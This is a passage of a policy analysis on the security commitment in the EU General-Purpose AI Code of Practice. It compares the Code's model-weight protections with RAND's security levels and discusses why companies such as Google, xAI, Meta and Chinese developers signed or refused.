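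Outside reviews are the clearest case of a weakened requirement. The default measure applies "as appropriate", and the objective applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A large company with a good security team can therefore conclude that it needs no outside review. But good internal teams also miss things, and their employer has an interest in a favourable assessment. RAND requires outside reviews from SL2 upward.

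| Protection | Status in Appendix 4 | RAND level at which it first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | Default | SL1 |
| Tracking of all copies of the weights | Default | SL2 |
| Outside security reviews | "As appropriate", and only if internal expertise is inadequate | SL2 |
| Bug bounties | "As appropriate" | SL2 |
| Hardened interfaces to the weights | Default | SL3 |
| Measures against insiders | Default | SL3 |
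| Security of the full supply chain | Not listed | SL3 |
| Two independent layers of security | Not listed | SL3 |
| Confidential computing | "As appropriate" | SL4 |
| Isolated storage for the weights | Not listed | SL4 |

The appendix thus comes close to SL3 in some places, goes beyond it in one and falls short of SL2 in another. It omits two important SL3 protections. RAND wants the company to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and it calls for two layers of security because a company at SL3 has to assume that attackers already have some access or ability it does not know about. A signatory probably needs both protections to stop the attackers in the glossary, and if so Measure 6.2 requires them. But the AI Office would have to argue this itself, since no line in the appendix requires them.

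Appendix 4 also does little to protect the methods behind a model, although the Act's Recital 115 lists algorithms among the things to secure. RAND's main recommendation for protecting methods is to divide up information so that few people know all of it, and the appendix contains nothing comparable. Its general measures would help against a hacker looking for source code, but they do little to stop employees from disclosing the methods they know.

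### What the AI Office sees, and what the public sees

Each signatory must describe its security to the AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, this report covers the Security Goal, all the security measures in place and how they meet the goal. The signatory must also justify every departure from a default measure and explain how far its protections align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights. No signatory has to reach a particular RAND level, but the AI Office can expect each one to show where it stands against that scale or a similar one.

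Measure 7.4 also requires signatories to give the AI Office any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If a company has not commissioned a review, the AI Office would depend on the company's own account of its security.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. This exception could matter most for the strongest defences, because a company that wants to withstand attacks from the most capable states may need help from its own government, and that government may forbid it to describe those defences to a foreign regulator.

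The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office does not have to approve it first. If the office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the risk landscape. It need not describe the security measures, so the AI Office may not read about the protection of the model's weights until three weeks after launch.

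Signatories must also update the report if they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or near miss. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, even if its security has. A company that halved its security team would then have to report the cut only if it materially undermined the company's case that the risks were acceptable.

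Very little of this reaches the public. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. CSET criticised these limits for significantly reducing public scrutiny.

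Some secrecy about security is justified, and little information was public before the Code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made to the US government. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 22.9%. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. As the paper notes, complete openness about security practices could undermine them, so a low score may partly reflect prudence. But a company could publish its Security Goal and the date of its last outside review without helping attackers, and the Code does not clearly require even that.

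### From Security Goal to Model Report

A company with 300 employees that has trained one model with systemic risk and sells access to it online would have to finalise its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch. It might start from METR's sample framework (2025), which draws mainly on the Code and has sections on record keeping, incident readiness and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

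The company's Security Goal starts with the attackers it must cover, which are insiders and the criminal group described in the glossary. The insiders include the model itself and twelve engineers who can access the weights without going through a hardened interface. The company's model is good at finding software flaws, though not as good as the leading models. The company writes that it does not yet expect state-backed groups to target it, but that it will expect this when its next model reaches a higher risk tier. The AI Office might reasonably question that timing, because a state could already want the current model for its ability to find flaws.

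Next, the company works through Appendix 4 and adopts 23 of the 25 default measures. It does not use integrity tests on staff because its lawyers believe national employment law forbids them. The objective of this default is to check that the protections against insiders work. The company instead hires an outside firm, gives one of the firm's testers an ordinary engineer's account, and asks the tester to copy a dummy file of weights without setting off an alarm. This looks like a good substitute, since it tests the protections directly.

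The other gap is confidential computing, which the company's chips do not support. Instead, the company puts the model on a separate group of servers, disables remote logins and requires two administrators to approve any change. This does not fully meet the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights while the model is running, because two administrators acting together could still read the memory. If the company treats this as a departure from the default, it has to defend a weak substitute. It could also argue that confidential computing was not "appropriate" for its systems. In that case, it arguably has not departed from the default and need not give a specific justification. It would still have to explain how its protections as a whole meet the Security Goal, but could do so in more general terms.

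In the Model Report, the company sets out its goal, measures and reasoning, and attaches the outside firm's findings. It compares its security with RAND's scale and volunteers that it meets most of SL3 but has only one layer of security in some places. A less conscientious company might write that its measures are "broadly aligned" with RAND's report, and the AI Office would have to ask what that meant.

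### Models weaker than one that anyone can download

Commitment 6 exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights are publicly available. A thief has little reason to steal such a model, since a better one can be downloaded for free.

Suppose a signatory still sells access to an older model, and no downloadable model is better. The signatory has to protect the model's weights against criminals and insiders. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that beats the older one on every test, Commitment 6 stops covering the signatory's model from that day, although nothing about the model or its users has changed. The exemption cannot apply to a model that is ahead of everything available for download, so it matters mainly for older models and smaller signatories.

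Mixed results are harder to judge. For example, the developer of the downloadable model might have removed material on cyberattacks from its training data, so that the model scores only 70% on a hacking test. The signatory's older model is worse at mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but it scores 80% on the hacking test, which measures a skill valuable to criminals.

The Code contains no test for whether one model is "inferior" to another. The glossary adds only that such comparisons concern a single version of each model. This can mislead, because a version that refuses to help with hacking may score badly on a hacking test even though a thief with the weights could retrain it to stop refusing. A sensible comparison would measure what each model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it, as the Code already requires for evaluations of systemic risk.

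Elsewhere, the chapter sets out a detailed test for a similar question. A signatory can treat a new model as similarly safe to an earlier one if the new model scores at most negligibly higher on every relevant benchmark and the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The signatory must also know the earlier model well and allow a margin for error. If the same test applied to the security exemption, the signatory in the example would have to keep protecting its model because of the hacking score. This seems the right result, and the AI Office could adopt that reading. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories which, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, exists to help them apply the Code coherently.

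Even with a good test, the exemption would be too broad, because it removes the whole commitment, including the protections against sabotage. An insider who tampers with a model used by millions of people could do serious harm even if better models are available for download. Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, as RAND noted. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so a signatory that stops protecting a model is relying on the AI Office's acceptance of the Code, which is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

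### Whether the flexibility is justified

A year before the final text, RAND discussed the choice between flexible and prescriptive security rules. It observed that general security frameworks had moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This is reasonable when the organisation bears most of the loss from a breach, but riskier when society bears much of it, because organisations "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what they need. RAND also saw a risk in detailed rules, since a company may concentrate on the listed requirements and neglect its particular weaknesses.

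The Code balances firm requirements with flexibility fairly well when it comes to criminals and insiders. It specifies which attackers signatories must defend against and what objectives they must meet, but lets them replace its listed measures with others that they can show work as well. A signatory with unusual hardware does not have to buy a particular product, and one that finds a better defence can use it immediately. The main defect is the rule on outside reviews. A company that may choose its own methods should have to let someone else check the result, but the Code largely leaves that decision to the company.

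The argument for letting each signatory decide whether to defend against state attackers is mostly about feasibility, since SL4 is expensive and it is doubtful that a company could reach SL5 alone. If the Code had required either level of everyone, smaller providers would have been in breach from the first day or would have refused to sign. There was also no detailed public standard for the top of RAND's scale when the Code appeared. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out ten months later, and its references include US government specifications for rooms that hold classified information and for equipment that leaks electromagnetic signals. Since Model Reports have to address relevant guidance, the AI Office can ask signatories how they compare with the new standard without any amendment to the Code.

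The attackers that the Code requires signatories to defend against are much weaker, though, than those it leaves to their discretion. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state-backed group as equivalent to a hundred specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, which is ten times the staff and budget of the criminal group in the glossary. The most capable countries can run more than a hundred such operations a year. A company could meet all of the Code's fixed requirements and still have little chance of stopping one.

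A signatory's duty to prepare for attacks by states depends on whether it expects them, and its expectations may be unreliable. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that judges the threat from known cases will therefore underestimate it. The AI Office could reject a signatory's claim that it doesn't expect state attackers if the claim is implausible, but the final text has no equivalent of the third draft's duty to work towards SL4.

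A signatory that does include state attackers can still be vague about them. RAND's top category of attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion for a single operation, a hundred times that of a standard state operation, and the term "state-backed groups" could refer to either. The drafters could have defined a state attacker in the glossary, as they did for criminals, and required developers of the most capable models to include it or explain why not. Companies would still have been free to choose their security measures. The AI Office may still be able to do something similar, since signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act.

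## Who signed, who signed in part and who refused

After the Code was published, providers had about three weeks to decide whether to sign before their duties under the AI Act began. The European Commission set no deadline, but it asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025. It wanted to know by then which providers would follow the Code and which would have to show compliance some other way.

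### What the Commission offered

The European Commission invited companies to sign the Code, promising them "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". These benefits would come mainly from the AI Office checking signatories against the Code's commitments.

The Commission also promised patience in the first year because companies would need time, and gave the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 as an example. The example was sensible, because a company can change its password policy in a week but may have to buy new servers before it can use confidential computing. The Commission was less clear about how patient the AI Office would be. In its guidance on signing, it wrote that the office would "not necessarily" consider a signatory with unfinished measures to have broken its commitments. In its questions and answers on the final text, it said without that qualification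 that the office would not consider such a company to have broken its commitments, and added that the office would not reproach it for violating the Act.

This leniency helped signatories less than it sounds, because the AI Office could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. The Commission said it would then use fines against providers "not fully compliant on that date", so a non-signatory that was slow to secure its weights but finished in time would probably have escaped a fine too. Signatories' one advantage that year was the AI Office's offer to work closely with them in particular so that their models could reach the EU market without delay. A launch needs no approval, so any delay would come mainly from a company's own doubts about whether it complied, which talking to the regulator early could resolve.

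From August 2026, keeping the commitments could also reduce a company's fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not said how large a reduction would be. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so a 10% reduction, for example, could save it up to €150 million. A company that signed the code but did nothing to carry out its commitments could expect no reduction.

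Signatories can also join the taskforce that the AI Office chairs. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most had done so by February 2026. Members can comment on guidance documents and hear what the office expects of them, while other providers can still answer public consultations. Much of the security commitment depends on words such as "appropriate" and "inferior", and members can argue for their reading of them before the AI Office settles on its own. For a large developer, this opportunity may be worth more than lighter paperwork.

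Signatories may withdraw at any time. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version, so they do not seem to be bound by changes they have not accepted.

Such easy terms make a signature weak evidence that a company has good security. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of providers with good security would sign, as would 80% of those with poor security. Someone who thought a company had a 50% chance of having good security should raise that estimate to only about 53% after learning that it had signed.

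### What a company must do if it refuses

A provider that does not sign has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its legal duties. In its guidelines on those duties, the European Commission (2025) suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models for testing, at any point in a model's life. This is because the AI Office will know less about how the provider complies and will need more detail, including about changes it makes to a model after release.

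For security, a gap analysis would compare a non-signatory's defences with the 25 objectives in Appendix 4. A provider might encrypt its weights and vet its staff but keep no register of the copies. If it had signed, it would have to show the AI Office an alternative that achieves the same objective, or it would be breaking a commitment. For a non-signatory, the gap is not in itself a breach. The company can argue that its protection is adequate as a whole, for example because the weights have never left one isolated group of servers. But it has to make that argument to officials who know the Code well and have already accepted it as adequate.

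Both signatories and non-signatories have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The decision whether to sign in the summer of 2025 therefore mostly concerned future models, and a company that planned few new releases in Europe had little need to sign immediately.

By August 2026 the AI Office expected providers to have signed the Code or complied with its chapters another way, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients when the office sent its first requests for information, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That makes it hard for outsiders to check whether non-signatories actually get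 more questions.

### The list and the names that left it

The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). It listed Elon Musk's xAI separately because xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list grew slightly over the winter and then shrank.

| Date of the list | Full signatories | Names added since the previous list | Names gone since the previous list |
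|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| September 2026 | 21 | None | None |

xAI appears on all four lists with the same note about its single chapter. There is no sign that any large developer had changed its position by early December 2026.

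The European Commission's page still listed 28 companies as signatories in April, but eight of them were no longer listed by 1 August, the day before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The Commission gives no reason on the page. All eight are little known, and none is known for developing large models.

The timing suggests a connection with enforcement. Companies that signed mainly for publicity may have withdrawn once breaking a commitment could have consequences. Alternatively, before its powers began, the AI Office may have removed companies that do not develop general-purpose models, since only providers and potential providers can sign. The second explanation seems somewhat likelier, because the companies that left have little to do with developing such models and no established developer left. Some may also have closed or changed their names, and Re-AuditIA and re-inventa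 could be the same company.

A company missing from the Commission's list has not necessarily withdrawn, because the list includes only signatories that agree to appear. Dated notices of withdrawal would show whether a company had left, and the Commission could publish them without revealing anything about any company's security.

### The few signatures that matter for security

The departures and most of the remaining signatures hardly affect the protection of model weights, because few signatories have models with systemic risk. A company that neither has such a model nor plans one may still sign the safety and security chapter, but the European Commission then expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The public list does not show which companies have done so. The count of 21 full signatories therefore does not mean that 21 companies have promised to protect their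 weights from professional criminals.

Judging by the models they offer, the signatories most likely to have the extra duties are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The chairs said they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, and a count of seven is within that range. Most of the other signatories make smaller or more specialised models, or mainly build products on models. For example, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Fastweb is an Italian telecommunications company.

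On this narrower count, most of the best-known Western developers accepted the security commitments, and Meta was the main exception. Nvidia, which mostly sells chips but also publishes models, is not on the list of signatories either.

The theory of the shadow of hierarchy predicted roughly this, with large providers signing close to the date when the threat became concrete. Google announced its decision on 30 July 2025 and xAI on 31 July, but the Commission had asked for signatures by 1 August, so the timing is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. A better test came a year later, when fines were about to become possible, and no large provider that had stayed out is known to have joined. Approaching enforcement may still have changed how those providers secured their models.

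The news service MLex reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If they signed because of European pressure, we could infer very little from their signatures about what they thought of the text. The accusation is hard to accept in full, because Meta, a large American company, refused to sign, and the AI Office could not have fined it for another year. But the Commission did apply some pressure by telling companies that those outside the Code would face more questions.

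### Google and Microsoft

Google signed the whole Code, but with reservations. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, wrote that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals". He added that the company was still concerned that the Act and the Code would slow AI development and deployment in Europe, as Kroet reported.

Walker was reportedly concerned about speed. The security commitment could slow a company down, but he did not single it out. By then the drafters had also removed the duty to work towards SL4, which would have slowed research most.

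Google declined single commitments under the disinformation code, but the AI Code lets companies leave out only whole chapters. Google could have left out the chapter on copyright or the one on safety and security, but it signed both.

Google may have signed because it already did most of what the Code required, so signing added little burden. Or it may have found the requirements burdensome but had too much business in Europe to risk a hostile regulator. The legal threat made a difference only in the second case. Comparing Google's security before July 2025 with the measures in its first Model Report would help show which explanation is right, but only Google and the AI Office can make that comparison.

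On the day that Meta refused, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduced part of the Reuters report, also quoted him welcoming "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry". This fits the idea that companies valued access to the regulator. Microsoft had also asked for security rules based on outcomes, and the final text largely provides them, so its signature is unsurprising and does not show that it would have accepted the stricter drafts.

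### xAI

According to the business news site PYMNTS, AI developers had asked the Commission to let them choose which parts of the Code to sign, and many in the creative industries were wary of the idea. xAI is the only company the Commission lists as leaving out any chapters. It rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, the latter being the one the creative industries cared about most.

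xAI announced its choice in a post on X. It said it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach. The post is quoted by Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

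xAI's decision to sign only the safety and security chapter is more informative than a full signature would have been, because xAI judged the chapters separately. It expected the benefits of signing that chapter to outweigh the burdens, but expected the opposite for the other two, although the Commission offered much the same benefits. Security was evidently not what made the Code burdensome for xAI. That is a little surprising, since Appendix 4 contains hardware requirements and the other two chapters are mostly about documents and policies. But documents and policies can be burdensome too, because a developer that describes its training data and promises to respect copyright may give the owners of that data something to use in court.

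xAI's signature does not show that its security was good. The company may already have had most of the protections in place. It may instead have decided that terms such as "appropriate" left it enough room, that it faced no risk of fines in the first year and that it could withdraw later. It may also have signed for publicity, since its founder has often warned about the dangers of AI, or for the sake of the chapter's nine other commitments.

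xAI's Security Goal and its first Model Report would help to separate these explanations. If the protections were already there, the report should describe controls with a history, such as past audits of who could access the weights. A report that consisted mostly of plans, or that used "as appropriate" to leave out encryption of the weights in use, outside reviews and simulated attacks, would suggest that xAI had signed because the wording was loose. The AI Office should have these documents, but xAI does not have to publish them.

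Twitter left the EU's code on disinformation seven months after Musk bought the company, so he does not seem to value good relations with the Commission for their own sake. That is a reason to think xAI signed because it found at least this chapter tolerable on its merits.

### Meta

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he did not mention security. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports his statements.

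The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and stays within the scope of the Act. This is legally correct because nobody has to sign. But Kaplan had a point in practice, since a non-signatory that follows the Commission's suggestion will still measure itself against the Code. A measure that went beyond the Act could then put pressure on companies that never accepted it.

The complaint about scope is as weak against the security measures as it was during the drafting, because any useful guidance on "adequate" protection has to add detail that the Act lacks. Kaplan's other complaint, about uncertainty, is more plausible, because a signatory can't be sure how the AI Office will read "appropriate". But a company that refuses to sign has only the word "adequate" to go on, which is even vaguer.

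In 2025 the security commitment would have been a relatively light burden for Meta. Meta published the weights of its best-known models, the Llama series, so it would have had to guard each new model only until its release. This burden is therefore unlikely to have been a main reason Meta refused to sign.

Meta could also have signed only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did two weeks later, but it still hadn't done so in September 2026. This suggests that its objections went beyond copyright and transparency. They may not have been about security, though, because the chapter covers much else, including risk assessments and detailed reports to the AI Office.

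Meta's later Muse models are closed, so it now has a commercial reason to protect their weights from theft. The legal duty to protect them also no longer ends soon after training. If a Muse model carries systemic risk and Meta offers it in the EU, Article 55 requires Meta to protect it for as long as the company keeps it. Muse models also do not get the extra time allowed for models released before August 2025.

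Meta did not sign the Code even after moving to closed models. If it had stayed out because the rules suited open models badly, that move should have made signing more attractive. Its reasons therefore probably had little to do with open weights, unless it did not want to reverse a decision it had announced so firmly. Meta may well have improved its security in the meantime for commercial reasons, but a list of who signed and who refused would not show this.

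Meta's conduct elsewhere gives some clues about its reasons. In June 2026, the White House was urging it to join a voluntary review to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their AI models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). By the end of July, Meta had signed a different code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by then. In September, Meta signed a US pact called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is based on independent audits and internal controls. The pact has no legal force, but its supporters call it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it himself (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI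 accord*).

| Company | General-Purpose AI Code | EU code on AI-generated content | US Joint Commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

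Meta signed the content code, so it probably does not refuse European codes on principle. It may have mainly wanted to avoid the copyright chapter, since neither the content code nor the US pact contains comparable commitments. But that would not explain why Meta did not sign the security chapter alone or why it was late to join the American review.

Meta may dislike showing its models to governments, which would fit all four cases better. The General-Purpose AI Code and the American review both give officials a close look at a company's models. The content code is about labelling what the models produce, and the US pact leaves companies to "police themselves", according to the headline of Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). But four cases are few, and Meta may have had a separate reason for each. If it joined the American review and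 still refused the security chapter, its objection would seem to be to European regulators in particular. If it signed only the security chapter, its original objection would seem to have been to copyright or transparency.

Microsoft and Amazon both signed the EU Code and attended the White House meeting but did not sign the US pact, as Stan reported. Few people would conclude from this that their security was worse than Meta's. A company's decision to sign depends on who is asking, what the text says and who wrote it, and its defences may play only a small part.

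### The Chinese developers

No major Chinese developer has signed. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as examples, and none of them was on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. Meta publicly explained its refusal, but the Chinese companies' reasons have to be inferred from their circumstances.

Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so the Code's security commitment would apply to those models only before release, as it would have for Llama. Signing would therefore require little of these companies, but it would also be less useful to them, because they would gain legal certainty about a duty that hardly affects them. Open weights can explain indifference to the security chapter, but not why these companies also did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, where they had as much to gain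 as anyone. Open weights also don't explain the case of Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the largest closed.

Some Chinese models may also have fallen outside the security duty because training them took less than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By that rule, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The European Commission's counting rules may also keep some models below the threshold. Under its guidelines, a developer that trains a model on the outputs of a larger one need not count the computation used to train the larger model. Later and bigger models may well have crossed the threshold,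 so this explanation becomes weaker over time.

A company that does little business in Europe would have less reason to sign the Code and less to lose by refusing. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so it could still be large. But the company would lose less by leaving the market, and the AI Office may find it difficult to collect money from a company with no offices or assets in the EU. The lower administrative costs that come with signing are also worth little to a company that sells little in Europe.

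Distrust might also discourage Chinese companies from signing. A signatory with a systemic-risk model has to tell European officials how it protects the model's weights and from whom. A Chinese company might fear that this information would reach Western governments or competitors, and its own government might not allow it to share the details. The Code's exception for national security law might cover such omissions, but a Model Report missing most of its security section would do little to show compliance.

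The code on AI-generated content helps to judge these explanations, because its signatories must mark AI output but need not disclose how they guard their model weights. If fear of revealing security measures were the main obstacle, Chinese developers should have been readier to sign this code. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the European Commission's list of its signatories on 18 November 2026. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker with large sales in Europe, was on the list and had signed both sections. One company is thin evidence, but Lenovo's signature fits the view that the size of a company's European business matters more than its nationality.

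Alibaba is the best company to watch because it has both closed models and a cloud business with European customers. If the size of a company's European business determines whether it signs, Alibaba should sign before DeepSeek, and its interest in signing should grow with its European sales. If it signed only the transparency and copyright chapters, the reverse of xAI's choice, that would be good evidence that the security chapter was the obstacle. So far it has signed nothing, which could mean either that it distrusts the AI Office or that it considers the European market too small to justify the effort.

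## What signatories did in the year before enforcement

Between 2 August 2025 and 1 August 2026, the AI Office could not fine companies for breaching Article 55. It could ask them questions, and signatories had promised to send it certain documents. If the Code changed anything about security that year, it did so through discussions, documentation and companies' knowledge that fines were coming.

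### Supervision by conversation

A provider first notified the Commission that a model had crossed the computing threshold or soon would. A signatory then sent the AI Office its Framework, followed by a Model Report for each new model it placed on the market. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance, so the office probably learned about a company's security mainly when it launched a new model.

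According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent the year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, informal talks about how a provider meets its duties. The Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. It expected to continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026, and to use formal powers where they were not enough.

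A company that seeks advice from the regulator assessing it risks exposing its weaknesses. An engineer who admits that nobody has a full list of the copies of a model's weights may get useful advice, but also shows the regulator what to investigate. This risk was smaller in the first year because the Commission had promised signatories patience and could not yet fine them. Companies therefore had more reason to be candid then than they will have again, and the AI Office may have learned things that it would struggle to find out from them later.

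It is hard to tell whether it did. The Commission does not say how many notifications, reports or dialogues there were. It describes the dialogues as meant to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives no example of a practice that improved and does not mention security separately.

*Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) reported in April that the Commission was discussing several models with Anthropic, including cybersecurity models that the company did not yet offer in the EU. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that Anthropic had committed to the Code and that the Code required it to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

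The spokesman relied on the signature rather than on the statute. A non-signatory could have argued with some plausibility that it had no obligation to the Commission for a model it had not placed on the European market. This is the best public sign that a signature was useful to the AI Office during the year. It does not show that the two sides discussed how Anthropic protected the models from theft, although a model that is good at finding software flaws is an obvious target.

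The taskforce of signatories first met in January 2026, nearly halfway through the year. Unlike in a dialogue between one company and the regulator, companies in the taskforce also hear one another, which should help them agree on how to read words such as "appropriate". The danger is that, because of how the Code defines best practice, if members agreed that confidential computing was premature, their agreement would help make it so. The main safeguard is that the AI Office chairs the meetings.

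### What the companies have published

It is unclear whether signatories must publish their Security Goals, so outsiders comparing them have to use the safety frameworks that companies also publish for other reasons. The table covers the seven signatories most likely to have models with systemic risk.

| Company | Document | Attackers named | RAND level or equivalent | Outside review of security | Relation to the Code |
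|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (latest version May 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025, since extended) | Non-state attackers, under the security standard it adopted in May 2025 | Its own scale (ASL-3) | Independent assessors | Written for California's law "and other regulatory requirements" |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | None | None | Audits, certification and other external assessments | Cites the Code and serves as a public summary under it |
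| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Implied by the RAND levels | RAND levels matched to model capabilities | No substantive process | Published two months after the Code |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | None | No substantive process | Predates the final Code |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Unclear | None | No substantive process | Predates the final Code |
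| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | None | No substantive process | Published six weeks after the Code |
| Mistral AI | No published framework | | | | |

Some of these rows may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, noted in July that Google DeepMind and xAI were among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It still urged Mistral to publish one. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it should have given the AI Office a Framework, but the public can't see it.

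Whereas xAI named an attacker but said almost nothing about how it would stop one, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a two-page section on security measures that does not identify the attackers they should withstand. According to that section, OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, limits how fast data can pass through the interfaces, screens staff and contractors, and runs models in sandboxes. A Model Report must contain both the security goal and the measures, so each company should have told the AI Office what it left out in public.

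OpenAI does not mention confidential computing or a register of every device that holds the weights, both of which are in Appendix 4. But it calls its list non-exhaustive, so the omissions are only weak evidence that it lacks these measures. Its outside checks include a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These checks are useful, and business customers commonly ask for them. But confirming that the controls ran as described does not show that they would stop ten professional attackers from getting the weights. Red-teaming comes closer to showing this, but OpenAI lists it without saying who does it or how often.

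On 31 July 2026, two days before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of how its work matches the European rules. The account cites OpenAI's tests before release, its outside testers, the reports it publishes with major models, and its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary safety policy it has had since 2023. For security, it mostly refers readers to the Frontier Governance Framework. Its cybersecurity section covers keeping OpenAI's models from helping hackers and giving defenders access to them, but does not discuss how OpenAI protects its own weights. The account adds almost nothing to the May document as evidence on Commitment 6.

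### How outsiders graded the frameworks

No independent assessment has tested whether the companies meet Commitment 6. The most detailed independent assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or more researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

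Total scores were low, with Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20%, Microsoft and Amazon at 18% each, and xAI at 16%. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, and a company that copied the best available answer to every criterion would have scored only 54%.

On security, the researchers assessed separately whether a company had stated how secure a model must be at a given level of capability, and how well it described and verified its protections. This split is close to the Code's own division between the Security Goal and the measures that meet it. On the first question, Google DeepMind scored 75% because it tied RAND levels to its capability thresholds and gave reasons, although it only "recommended" the stronger security. OpenAI had the lowest score, 10%. On the second, Amazon led with 74%, followed by Microsoft (49%) and Anthropic and OpenAI (40% each), while xAI scored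 zero.

Amazon earned its score with almost three pages of detail, including the names of its encryption standards. Much of this material probably existed before Amazon considered the AI Act, because Amazon also rents computing power to other companies, which want to know how it protects their data.

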